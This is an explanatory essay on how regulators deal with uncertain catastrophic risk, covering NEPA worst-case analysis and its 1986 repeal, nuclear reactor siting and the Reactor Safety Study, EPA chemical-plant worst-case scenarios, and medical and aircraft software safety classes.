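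A group of people who lived near or used the forests sued the Bureau. One of the Bureau's experts admitted that scientists were uncertain whether 2,4-D caused cancer. The trial court found that nobody knew what dose was safe, or whether any dose was, and it banned further spraying until the Bureau produced a worst-case analysis. The Ninth Circuit upheld the ban in *Southern Oregon Citizens Against Toxic Sprays, Inc. v. Clark* (1983).

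The appeals court rejected all three of the Bureau's arguments. The Bureau first argued that a court should require a worst-case analysis only after finding that the worst case was probable or reasonably likely. The judges answered that this contradicted the rule's text, which required an analysis and a statement of how probable or improbable the worst case was. The Bureau also argued that the Environmental Protection Agency had already registered the herbicides under the federal pesticide law, and that the duty did not extend to the shorter environmental assessments it used to update its statement each year.

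The Ninth Circuit distinguished the case from the one in Galveston, where the tanker disaster had a low probability and the uncertainty was about its effects. In Oregon nobody could say how probable any harm was, so the herbicide case is the closer match to the worst-case rule. But the evidence for the harm was also thinner, because a supertanker can obviously spill its oil, whereas the evidence for a cancer risk was largely that no one had established a safe dose.

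In its *Reply Brief for the Petitioners*, the Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to take the case. It called the ruling an illogical expansion of the environmental law because the Bureau would have to reassess chemicals that another agency had already approved. The complaint about duplicated work was reasonable, but approval does not settle a question that scientists cannot answer. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

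The regulation required agencies to write an analysis but not to adopt safeguards. The rulings still had large practical effects, because courts could stop an activity until the analysis was done. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), the Forest Service region that covers California stopped spraying herbicides for five years after a federal judge in Oregon banned spraying in the Pacific Northwest.

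### Why the Council repealed the rule

The Council first tried a smaller change. In August 1983 it proposed guidance limiting the regulation to harms above an initial threshold of probability. Critics said this would weaken the analysis of improbable but severe harms. The guidance would also have been hard to apply in a case like the Oregon one, where nobody could tell whether the harm was above the threshold. The Council withdrew it and in December 1984 asked for comments on the whole regulation. It received 161 responses, including 68 from business and industry, 33 from public interest groups and 23 from federal agencies. Most respondents reported problems with worst-case analysis but accepted that agencies had to deal with missing information somehow.

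The Council's first argument for repeal, in the Federal Register (1985), was that the inquiry had no natural end, because anyone can make a worst case worse by adding another variable. The Forest Service's later study for California included a scenario of this kind. According to the Los Angeles Times, a helicopter accidentally sprayed a person who then drank tainted water, ate tainted food and walked onto sprayed land. The study found that this person could be in significant danger, but the Forest Service expected most residents and visitors to receive less than one ten-thousandth of the dose that had caused ill effects in laboratory studies.

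The Council's second complaint was that analysts had no accepted method for worst-case analysis. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, wrote to the Council that the regulation seemed unconnected to the disciplines that had developed rational ways of handling uncertainty. He was not surprised that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis".

The Council also thought litigation had made things worse, because courts were making agencies spend time and money on analyses that decision-makers did not find useful. Its main example was the Ninth Circuit's *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark*, a 1984 sequel to the herbicide case. The court ordered the Bureau to prepare an analysis assuming the herbicides caused cancer. The Bureau had objected that this would be pure guesswork, because no credible data showed that cancer could occur at any dose.

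*NEPA Alive and Well* (Mandelker, 1989) gives a plainer account, in which agencies resented the time, expense and difficulty of the analyses and the Council responded by revoking the rule. The two accounts are compatible, because an analysis can be both a burden on the agency and a poor use of its time. We cannot tell from the agencies' resentment which complaint mattered more.

The argument about endless variables is much stronger against some worst cases than others. In Galveston the worst case had a physical limit, because a tanker cannot spill more oil than it carries. But in the herbicide case, an analyst could keep adding routes of exposure and had no agreed safe dose at which to stop.

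### Credible evidence in place of the worst case

The Council published the new text on 25 April 1986, and it took effect on 27 May. The table compares it with the old one.

| | 1978 text | 1986 text |
|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Significant adverse effects | Reasonably foreseeable significant adverse effects |
| Essential information at an acceptable cost | Agency obtains it | Agency obtains it |
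| Information the agency cannot obtain | Worst-case analysis | Evaluation based on credible scientific evidence |
| Weighing the need for the action against the harm | While preparing the statement | After the statement is complete |
| Probability of the harm | Agency must indicate it | Optional |

Under the new text, an agency that could not get the information had to disclose this in its statement and explain why the information was relevant. It also had to summarise the existing credible scientific evidence and evaluate the possible harm with methods that scientists generally accept.

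The new regulation still covered improbable catastrophes. It defined "reasonably foreseeable" to include catastrophic harms with a low probability, as long as the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, was not "based on pure conjecture" and was within the rule of reason. The Council mentioned the recent disaster at Bhopal, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people, and claimed that its new approach would do more than the old one to prevent such events.

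Many people asked the Council to define "credible". It gave a dictionary definition, "capable of being believed", and refused to prescribe a method such as formal risk assessment, because agencies faced many kinds of uncertainty and a method could soon become outdated. It did say that credible evidence included responsible opposing views, so an agency could not rely only on scientists who agreed with it. However, the agency still decided which opposing views were responsible.

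In 1985 the Council called scientific credibility the threshold that triggered an agency's duties, but in 1986 it agreed with a commenter that missing information was the trigger and that credibility was only a standard for the analysis that followed. The change mattered less than it might seem, because the final text covered only reasonably foreseeable harms, and its definition included an improbable catastrophe only if credible evidence supported the analysis. An agency that found no such evidence could still conclude that it had nothing to analyse.

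The loss of a supertanker's cargo would pass the new test, since tankers do sink and the tides in the bay were known. The Council described its proposal as consistent with the Galveston ruling on remote harms. The herbicide case is less clear. If a responsible group of scientists had evidence that 2,4-D caused cancer at low doses, the Bureau would have to report and evaluate it. If all anyone could show was that no safe dose had been established, the Bureau would probably have to report that and nothing more.

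The worst-case rule for risk tiers combines parts of both versions of the regulation. Like the 1986 text, it requires evidence for the path to harm, so ignorance alone would not put a herbicide in the top tier. If that evidence exists but nobody can support or bound the probability, the rule uses the worst outcome, as in the 1978 approach.

The Council also stopped requiring agencies to indicate a probability. When one commenter wanted agencies to state how likely each harm was, the Council answered in the Federal Register that they were free to do so, and encouraged it when the data were relatively reliable. Dropping the requirement avoids made-up figures, but a reader may learn of a possible catastrophe without learning whether the agency considers it a real prospect.

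### The defence of the old rule

Nicholas Yost, who was the Council's general counsel when it wrote the 1978 regulations, was among those who opposed weakening the rule. The Fifth Circuit had already made the central argument for the rule in the Galveston case. The court reasoned that the rule prevented agencies from using their own ignorance as an excuse, while still letting them proceed if they openly addressed the uncertainty.

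Some opponents of the repeal told the Council they suspected that agencies were resisting worst-case analysis to avoid admitting what their preferred projects might do. They asked the Council to find out whether preparing such an analysis was really impossible. The Council conceded that it was possible but called the technique flawed, and insisted that the new text would leave no loophole for reluctant agencies.

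Another commenter disputed the Council's account of the court cases, saying that no appeals court had required a worst-case analysis without some supporting scientific opinion, evidence or experience. The Council replied that further review had convinced it the requirement was flawed in any case, and did not defend its earlier account. The Galveston ruling supports the commenter, because the judges looked for a body of data before ordering the analysis. The second herbicide ruling fits the Council's account better, if the Bureau was right that there was no credible evidence of cancer.

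Some proposals would have amended the rule instead of repealing it. One was to add the rule of reason to the existing text. Another was to replace "worst case" with a "spectrum of events", which was close to what the Council's 1981 guidance had recommended. This would have addressed the worry that a single lurid scenario would dominate the statement. The Council rejected the spectrum proposal, arguing that the evidence, not a fixed number of outcomes, should determine the breadth of the analysis.

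### The Supreme Court's ruling and the withdrawal of 2025

The Ninth Circuit continued to require worst-case analyses after the repeal. In the court's view, the 1978 regulation restated a duty that courts had already found in the Act, so the Council could not remove that duty by changing the regulation. *Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989) describes two such rulings that the Supreme Court agreed to review.

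One case concerned a plan for a large downhill ski resort in a national forest. The Forest Service had studied the likely effects on wildlife and air quality. The Ninth Circuit held that if the Service had trouble getting enough information for a reasoned assessment, it had to project the worst possible consequences from the information available.

In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the Act does not require a worst-case analysis. Earlier cases had required agencies only to describe environmental effects, even where there was substantial uncertainty, so the 1978 regulation had added a new requirement. The Council was free to withdraw it, and the justices thought it had good reason to, given how much the rule had been criticized. They accepted that the new text was meant to avoid distorting decisions "by overemphasizing highly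 speculative harms".

The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the old regulation might well have been a permissible reading of the Act, and acknowledged that it was in some respects more demanding than its replacement. Mandelker found the decision anticlimactic on worst-case analysis and thought it mattered more for its deference to the Council. This deference was the problem for opponents of repeal, because the courts would not preserve the rule once the Council stopped supporting it.

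The justices ruled on 1 May 1989, five weeks after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled a huge amount of oil. The question arose again in 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. By then, agencies had worked for more than two decades under a regulation that expressly covered improbable catastrophes. *Worst Case and the Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (Houck, 2010) argued that three existing laws should have anticipated the explosion and provided measures to prevent and cope with it.

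In 2025 the Council withdrew its regulations under the Act, including the 1986 test. This did not bring back the worst-case analysis, because the Supreme Court had already ruled that the Act itself does not require one.

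## Nuclear reactors and chemical plants: which accidents count as credible

Under the environmental rule, an agency could describe a worst case and still approve the project. Under the American rules for nuclear reactors and chemical plants, the assumed accident determines how far a reactor must be from a city, or how many safety duties a chemical plant has.

### The maximum credible accident

In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed American reactors, had almost no failure data to use in judging reactor sites. Experts agreed that a major accident was very unlikely, but many would not say how unlikely. *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962), usually known as TID-14844, quotes an earlier study in which some experts held that a numerical estimate of "a quantity so vague and uncertain" had no meaning.

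The Commission used the maximum credible accident in place of a probability. Analysts reviewed the foreseeable accidents at a plant and specified one whose hazard no other credible accident would exceed. For a water-cooled reactor, this was usually the complete rupture of a major coolant pipe. In such an accident, the water flashes to steam, the fuel melts, and part of the fuel's radioactive material escapes into the reactor building.

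The Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962), issued as 10 CFR Part 100, turned this accident into three distances:

- The reactor's owner must control an exclusion area around the plant. Someone who stands at its edge for the first two hours must not receive more than 25 rem to the whole body, or 300 rem to the thyroid from radioactive iodine. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose.)
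- Around that lies a low population zone, small enough in numbers that the authorities could probably protect or move the residents. The same dose limits apply at its outer edge, for someone who stays there while the whole radioactive cloud passes.
- The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people must be at least one and a third times as far away as the edge of that zone.

In an early draft of the guides, the Atomic Energy Commission calculated that a reactor producing 1,500 megawatts of heat needed an exclusion distance of 0.7 miles, an evacuation distance of 13.3 miles and a distance of 17.7 miles from a city. For a 100-megawatt reactor, the distances were 0.18, 2.2 and 2.9 miles.

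### An intact building around a melted core

DiNunno and colleagues chose mostly pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that all of the noble gases in the fuel, half of the iodine and 1% of the solids reach the reactor building, where half of that iodine sticks to surfaces and the rest stays in the air. They also assumed still, stable weather, which disperses a cloud slowly, and a wind that never shifts. They estimated that a shifting wind alone could reduce the dose by a factor of 2 to 50.

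DiNunno and colleagues' most favourable assumption was that the reactor building stays intact and leaks only 0.1% of its contents a day. At that rate, about 0.008% of the airborne iodine escapes in the first two hours. If the building failed at the start and all the airborne iodine escaped in that time, the release would be about 12,000 times as large. They acknowledged that a failed building would make the consequences many orders of magnitude worse, but they did not include such a failure in the accident they assumed.

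They gave no numerical cutoff between credible and incredible accidents. They included the clean break of a large pipe, even though they called it "an extremely unlikely event", but excluded the failure of the building. The two judgements also depended on each other, because a melting core might break the building. By 1967 the Commission's advisers recognised that this could happen in the larger reactors that utilities were ordering, and the Commission relied more on emergency cooling systems to stop the core from melting.

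The Atomic Energy Commission explained that it added a minimum distance to the nearest town to its siting rule partly because accidents worse than the assumed one were conceivable. It also wanted the isolation or protective equipment of novel reactors to reflect "the lack of certainty that only experience can provide". This second provision is close to the worst-case rule, since it requires more protection where there is less evidence.

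Applicants could also argue for shorter distances by adding equipment. TID-14844 took no credit for sprays and filters that clean the air inside the building, though it estimated that they could reduce the iodine by a further factor of 10 to 1,000. In its formula, the thyroid dose is inversely proportional to distance to the power of 1.5, so a spray that cut the iodine tenfold would shrink the 13.3-mile distance to about 2.9 miles (13.3 divided by 10 to the power of ⅔). The Commission later accepted such credit, so an applicant could build nearer a city by relying on equipment that had to work during the accident.

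### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor licensing that year, published the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400. In it, a team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to estimate the probabilities that earlier experts had declined to give.

They started from something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and followed the branches that led from it, depending on whether each safety system worked. To get the failure rate of a system they combined the failure rates of its parts. With invented numbers, suppose that a pipe breaks once in 10,000 years, emergency cooling fails one time in 100, and the building then fails one time in 10. The probability of the whole sequence is

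1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000 a year.

The team put the probability of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. By then, American commercial reactors had run for roughly 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the rule of three, that record alone showed only that the probability was below 1.5% a year, a limit 300 times the team's estimate. Nearly all of the support for the estimate therefore came from the model.

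The study also undermined the concept of the maximum credible accident. Small leaks and failures of routine equipment contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than a large pipe rupture did. The team also concluded that a melted core would often escape the building, usually by melting through the floor, in which case most of the radioactive material would stay in the ground.

Critics objected most to how confidently the study stated its results. The summary compared the risk of death from 100 reactors with the risk from meteorites, and its most prominent comparisons included early deaths but not later cancers. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported to the NRC that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated".

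One reason was the treatment of failures with a shared cause. Suppose two pumps each fail one time in 100. They fail together one time in 10,000 if their failures are independent, and one time in 100 if a single fault always disables both. Where the team could not tell how far failures were linked, it sometimes used the geometric mean of the two extremes, here one in 1,000, without any evidence about the pumps to support that number.

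The Lewis group still thought the method was valuable, especially for finding which failures matter most. This is reasonable, because a model can rank two faults correctly even if both its figures are ten times too low. But an upper bound that is too low cannot show that a harm lies below a ceiling. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

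Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The study had ranked this sort of small leak above the large pipe break. The reactor building held, and very little iodine got out. Regulators had assumed the wrong accident, but the strong building they required because of it still protected the public.

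### Estimates alongside fixed accidents

American regulators now use both approaches. A design-basis accident is one that a plant's designers must show its safety systems can handle, whatever its estimated frequency. The NRC's *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for License Renewal of Nuclear Plants* says that every plant's safety analysis includes a hypothetical design-basis accident because accidents that damage the fuel's metal cladding are infrequent but credible.

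Emergency planners also consider accidents more severe than the design basis. An NRC task force considered both design-basis accidents and "Class 9" accidents, the agency's term for more severe ones. It recommended planning for people to shelter or leave within about 10 miles of a reactor, and for contaminated food and water within about 50 miles.

Probability estimates mostly affect changes to existing requirements. In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using them to complement its fixed analyses. An operator that wants to relax a requirement can argue that the change would raise the yearly chance of core damage by less than one in a million, which the agency treats as very small. The operator must also show that the plant would keep its safety margins and several layers of protection.

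As of July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance* still contains the 1962 distance test, with its limits of 25 and 300 rem. The test now matters mainly for older plants because, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, applications for power reactors made after 10 January 1997 come under a separate part of the siting rule. The new Part 53, a licensing route that makes more use of risk estimates, keeps an assumed release and a whole-body limit of 25 rem over any two hours at the edge of the exclusion area, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the text, *Population-related considerations*.

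In July 2026 the NRC proposed a wider revision that would make the siting criteria more flexible, and its chairman said the revision would remove "unnecessary conservatism". The proposal was apparently still pending in October, when ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described a different measure as the first major reactor rule completed under the same presidential order.

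### How a worst case sorts chemical plants

The *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (40 CFR Part 68, 1994) apply to plants that hold more than a threshold amount of a listed toxic or flammable substance. They use a worst-case scenario when sorting each process at a plant, such as a tank and its connected pipes, into one of three programme levels.

Program 1, the lowest tier, requires the operator to report a worst case and a five-year accident history, coordinate with local emergency services, and certify that no further measures are necessary to prevent harm outside the plant. Program 2 adds a management system, a hazard review, written operating procedures and other prevention duties. Program 3 has the most extensive prevention requirements.

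A process qualifies for Program 1 only if its worst-case release would not reach any public receptor, meaning a home, school, hospital, office, park or other place outside the plant where the public could be exposed. Any other process goes into Program 3 if it belongs to one of ten listed industries, such as oil refining, or if the process safety standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers it. Otherwise it goes into Program 2, regardless of how far its worst-case release would reach.

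The rule requires the operator to assume the release of the largest amount held in a single vessel or pipe. A toxic gas escapes over ten minutes, so a 2,000-pound container of chlorine releases 200 pounds a minute. A toxic liquid spills all at once and spreads into a pool one centimetre deep. The release is at ground level, in a wind of 1.5 metres per second and very stable air, almost the same weather that DiNunno and colleagues had chosen.

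For toxic substances, the operator also uses the highest temperature of the previous three years. Air this stable occurs at night and record temperatures occur in the afternoon, so the combination is very unlikely. Operators who follow Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) guidance may assume 25°C instead. They may also use a higher wind speed or less stable air if three years of local records show that conditions were never worse than those values.

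Even if its calculated distance is short enough, a process fails the accident-history condition for Program 1 if a release from it in the previous five years caused a death or injury outside the plant, or a clean-up of a protected natural area. The condition is partly a check on the calculation, since a release that injured a neighbour suggests the calculated distance was too short.

A clean accident record alone is never enough to qualify a process for Program 1. Five years without an accident would show, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly probability of an accident is below about 45%.

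### A tank of propane

Suppose a chemical plant keeps 50,000 pounds (about 22,700 kilograms) of propane in one tank as a raw material. Because propane is a flammable gas, the operator assumes that the whole amount forms a cloud and explodes. The endpoint is the distance at which the blast wave falls to 1 pound per square inch, still enough to damage houses and injure people inside.

EPA (1999) supplies operators with data for such calculations. The agency's method converts the gas to an equivalent weight of TNT, counting 10% of its energy:

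D = 17 × (0.1 × W × H ÷ 4,680)^⅓

D is the distance in metres, W is the weight of the gas in kilograms, and H is the heat the gas gives off when burned, which for propane is about 46,300 kilojoules per kilogram, compared with 4,680 for TNT. The tank is equivalent to about 22,500 kilograms of TNT, which gives a distance of 480 metres.

The process can qualify for Program 1 if the nearest house is 600 metres away, but not if somebody later builds one 400 metres away. It would then probably move straight to Program 3, because OSHA's standard normally covers this much propane.

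The operator could return the process to the lowest level by halving the amount of propane stored. The distance depends on the cube root of the weight, so this would shorten it by only about a fifth, to 380 metres, which is just enough to qualify. But the operator could also qualify by keeping all 50,000 pounds on the site and splitting it equally between two tanks, because the rule considers only the largest single vessel.

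Two smaller tanks are safer than a single large tank if only one explodes, but they may not be much safer if a fire at one sets off the other. The prescribed "worst case" leaves out this kind of accident, even though a chain of explosions at a gas storage terminal in San Juanico, near Mexico City, killed about 500 people in 1984.

### Which protective equipment counts

An operator may count passive protection in the worst case if it would survive the event that caused the release. Passive equipment works without people, machinery or a supply of energy. For example, a wall around a tank of toxic liquid keeps the pool from a spill small, which slows evaporation. Active equipment, such as a gas detector that closes a valve, does not count.

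The distinction between a shut-off valve and a wall follows from sorting accidents by severity. A wall that survives the accident makes the release smaller, while a valve that works 999 times out of 1,000 makes a full release much rarer, but the whole tank still empties the one time it fails.

The rule is less strict about written procedures. The operator may take into account an administrative limit on how much a vessel holds, even though the limit depends on people obeying it. In the propane example, a written instruction to keep the tank half full would shorten the worst-case distance, but an automatic valve would not.

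For emergency planning, operators of Program 2 and 3 processes must also analyse at least one alternative scenario for each toxic substance and one for flammable substances as a group. These scenarios are closer to ordinary accidents, such as a split hose or an overfilled tank.

| | Worst-case scenario | Alternative scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | No estimate needed | More likely than the worst case |
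| Release | Largest single vessel or pipe | A plausible failure, such as a leaking valve |
| Weather | Slow wind and very stable air | Typical for the site |
| Protection that counts | Passive only | Passive and active |
| Effect on programme level | Can rule out Program 1 | None |

The alternative scenario must reach beyond the plant's boundary unless no such scenario exists. This stops an operator from choosing a leak too small to affect the neighbours.

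The rule's designers had not resolved the security risk of publishing worst cases. In 1999, after security officials warned that terrorists could use the results to choose targets, Congress restricted public access to them. The same law exempted most propane held as fuel from the rule, which is why the example concerns propane used as a raw material.

The EPA last amended the rule's worst-case scenario section in 1999, according to the Code of Federal Regulations, although it changed other parts of the rule in 2017, 2019 and 2024. The 2024 amendments added duties, many due by May 2027, such as outside audits and studies of safer technology. They also moved the Program 1 test to a new paragraph, but several cross-references still point to the old one.

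In February 2026, the EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed cutting back the 2024 changes. The Office of Management and Budget lists expected savings of about $235 million to $242 million a year. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) still described the rule as a proposal.

### Why the two rules diverged

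Nuclear regulators moved from a fixed accident towards estimated probabilities, while chemical regulators kept a fixed accident for sorting sites and added more likely accidents for planning. Cost explains part of the difference. The Reactor Safety Study took about 70 person-years and $4 million to examine two reactors. Part 68 covers roughly 12,000 sites, many of them small. A local waterworks with a few containers of chlorine could not pay for such a study, but it can look up a distance in a table.

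Reactors resemble one another enough for engineers to pool failure records for pumps and valves, which is much harder for software. Chemical plants vary more, and an inspector would have trouble checking thousands of separate probability models. With a prescribed scenario, the inspector only has to check a few inputs, such as tank size and the distance to the nearest house.

The chemical rule is stricter than the worst-case rule in one respect, because no evidence about probability can lower the tier. An operator with a supported estimate of one in a million a year gets the same programme level as an operator with no estimate. Operators can lower their tier only by reducing the possible harm or moving the hazard further from people. The rule therefore gives them a good reason to store less of a dangerous substance, but it gives those outside Program 1 no reason to make a full release less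 likely.

The two rules also treat connected equipment differently. Under Part 100, an applicant with several interconnected reactors must assume that all of them release radioactive material at once, unless it can justify a smaller release. Under Part 68, connected tanks count as a single process when deciding whether the rule applies, but the operator only has to assume that one of them fails.

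## Medical and aircraft software: classes set by severity

Engineers can pool failure records for pumps because pumps wear out, and a thousand pumps of one model fail at different times. Software does not wear out, and its faults are design mistakes that are in every copy from the first day and give the same wrong result whenever the triggering circumstances arise. Failures still look random because nobody knows which inputs trigger a fault or when a user will enter them. A program therefore has a failure rate in a given use, but a very low rate is extremely hard to measure.

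Some manufacturers have estimated the probability of software failure anyway. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner (1993) reported in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that the manufacturer's safety analysis had put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without any justification. An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained one of the same software faults, but it hurt nobody because separate hardware circuits stopped the beam.

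### Three billion hours of testing

Aviation regulators want any failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. In 1993 two pairs of researchers concluded that testing could not show that software meets such a figure. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA wrote *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London wrote *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.

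Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). Setting that chance to 5%, as in the rule of three, gives the length of test needed for 95% confidence:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 ÷ λ

If λ is one in a billion, T is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one unit. Testers running 10,000 units at once would need 34 years. A fleet of 5,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 200 years to log those hours in service. Strictly speaking, any change to the program would restart the count, because a correction can introduce a new fault.

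Butler and Finelli also considered a shortcut in which two teams write separate programs for the same job, and each program fails once in 100,000 hours. Testers could demonstrate that rate by running 100 units of each program for about four months. If the failures are independent, both programs will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, which is better than the target.

It is difficult to show that the failures are independent. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program through a million test cases, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Butler and Finelli argued that an experiment to establish independence at very low failure rates would itself take more testing than is feasible.

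Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem as Bayesians. If an engineer starts with no strong opinion about the failure rate and the program then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours is

t ÷ (t + s)

After a year without failures, the chance of another such year is therefore only one half. To bring the chance of failure in the next hour down to one in a billion, the engineer needs about a billion hours without failure. Someone who was nearly certain beforehand that the program was reliable could accept a much shorter test, but would need evidence to justify that certainty. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a good development process or experience with earlier products could provide enough of it.

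### The 2006 medical standard

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires a manufacturer that cannot estimate the probability of a harm to list the possible consequences and use those to evaluate and control the risk. The accompanying guidance suggests judging such a risk by the nature of the harm alone, or using a reasonable worst-case probability, which may be 1. Its examples include software failure, sabotage and hazards too new to be well understood. This provision is very close to the worst-case rule, because it applies only where nobody can estimate the probability.

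IEC 62304 treats all medical software as if its failure rate were unknown. The first edition, *Medical device software* (2006), based the work required of a manufacturer on three safety classes. Software went into class C if its failure could lead to death or serious injury, class B if it could lead only to a lesser injury, and class A if it could cause no injury. An injury was serious if it was life-threatening, caused permanent damage, or needed treatment to prevent permanent damage.

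The manufacturer had to assume that the software would fail, so the severity of the possible harm determined the class. Experts from industry and from notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices for the European market, explained the procedure in Team-NB's *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Implementation of EN 62304:2006* (2013). Software started in class C, and the manufacturer had to justify a lower class. In one example, a program flips a medical image, and a doctor confuses left with right and amputates the wrong leg. Such a program belonged in class C even if a surgical team would almost always notice the error.

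Only hardware controls could lower the class, and only by one level. Training, warnings in the manual and review by a doctor did not count. One manufacturer complained to Team-NB that auditors were putting most diagnostic software in class C. It said the auditors relied on the words "directly or indirectly" in the definition of serious injury, and that somebody could always think of a very improbable scenario far from current medical practice. The complaint resembles the one about endless variables that helped end the American rule on environmental impact statements.

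### What the 2015 amendment changed

The Johner Institute writes that the 2015 amendment deleted the requirement to assume a 100% probability of failure, but the same article quotes the amended standard as still requiring manufacturers to assume a failure probability of 1 when they determine the safety class.

IEC's *Medical device software* (2015) replaces the clause that contained the old sentence. Under the new clause, the manufacturer uses a flowchart to classify software by the harm to which it can contribute "in a worst-case-scenario". The flowchart includes the instruction to assume a probability of 1. The committee therefore removed the old wording but kept the assumption, and expressly limited it to classification.

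The amendment made a bigger change to how manufacturers assess what happens after the software fails. The manufacturer now considers every control outside the software and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is, the software goes into class A, even when the harm would be death. If it is not, the software goes into class B or C depending on the severity of the harm. A low probability that the software fails still cannot lower the class, but a low probability of a later step, such as a nurse overlooking a wrong dose, can.

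The committee also widened the list of controls that count to include independent software systems and health care procedures as well as hardware, and it removed the limit of one level. The amendment deletes the words "directly or indirectly" from the definition of serious injury.

The Johner Institute objects that the new definitions of classes B and C refer to unacceptable risks, although manufacturers generally may not sell a device with an unacceptable risk. The wording is awkward, but the definitions refer to the risk that the manufacturer calculates by assuming the software has failed, not to the risk from the finished device.

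### Classifying a syringe pump

Take an invented pump that delivers morphine, with software that controls the speed of its motor. Under the 2015 text, the manufacturer goes through these steps:

1. The software starts in class C.
2. The manufacturer asks whether a software failure could contribute to a hazardous situation. It could, by running the motor too fast.
3. The manufacturer assumes that this failure happens and looks for controls outside the software. The first design has none.
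4. A patient who receives too much morphine may stop breathing and die. The risk is unacceptable and the harm is as severe as possible, so the software stays in class C.

Now suppose an engineer adds gearing that limits the syringe's speed, so that it can cause nothing worse than nausea. The software moves to class B, or to class A if the manufacturer's criteria for acceptable risk allow some nausea. Under the 2006 edition, class B would have been the lowest class available.

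Suppose the engineer instead adds a second processor, with its own flow sensor and software, that stops the pump when the flow is too high. An overdose could still kill, but only if this monitor also fails. If the monitor misses one overdose in 10,000 and one missed overdose in 10 is fatal, the probability of death once the main software has failed is

1 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

If the manufacturer's criteria accept that figure, the main software can move all the way to class A.

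The one-in-10,000 figure also needs evidence, because part of the monitor is software. By the rule of three, 30,000 trials without a failure would be enough if they resemble real overdoses, and a test bench can feasibly run that many. The monitor's software stays in class C, because its failure would let through the overdose it is meant to stop. The manufacturer has therefore moved the most demanding work from a large program to a small one, which is easier to test thoroughly.

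| Control added to the pump | 2006 edition | 2015 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Gearing that limits the motor | Can lower the class by one level | Can lower the class to B or A |
| Separate processor with its own software | No effect | Can lower the class |
| Nurse who checks the dose | No effect | Can lower the class |
| Extra check within the same software system | No effect | No effect |

The manufacturer has to verify that each control works. According to the Johner Institute, this usually means usability tests for a human check. The chemical plant rule is much stricter about which controls count. It includes a wall around a tank but not an automatic valve.

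A manufacturer can also divide the software into parts. Each part inherits the class of the whole unless the manufacturer shows that the part cannot contribute to equally severe harm. A part that only records usage statistics could have a lower class if it runs on a separate processor and shares nothing with the motor control.

### Aircraft software levels

Aircraft engineers also start from the worst effect of a failure. The Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular AC 25.1309, revised in 2024, describes how to assess the systems of large aircraft. DO-178, a standard from the American aviation body RTCA, sets out the development work for each of five software levels.

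| Worst effect of the failure | Limit for the aircraft system, per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | No calculation needed | D |
| No effect on safety | None | E |

The limit for catastrophic failures is based on past accident rates. Aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or about one per 10 million flight hours. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate equally among them.

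Engineers use the failure rates of hardware parts to calculate whether the hardware meets these limits, but they make no such calculation for software. The 1988 edition of the circular explained that nobody can assess the number or kind of errors left in a program after design and testing. Under DO-178, a software level does not imply a failure rate, so a safety analyst cannot enter "level A" in a calculation as if it meant one failure in a billion hours.

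A higher level requires more thorough tests. Suppose a program deploys the thrust reversers only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle. At level C, the testers need only one test, which runs the line of code that deploys the reversers. At level B, they also need a test in which the reversers stay shut. At level A, they have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the wheels on the ground, and one with only the throttle at idle.

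Independent designs can lower the level assigned to aircraft software, but by less than in medicine. Under ARP4754A, a companion standard for aircraft systems, engineers who protect against a catastrophic failure with two independent functions can develop both at level B, or one at level A and the other no lower than level C.

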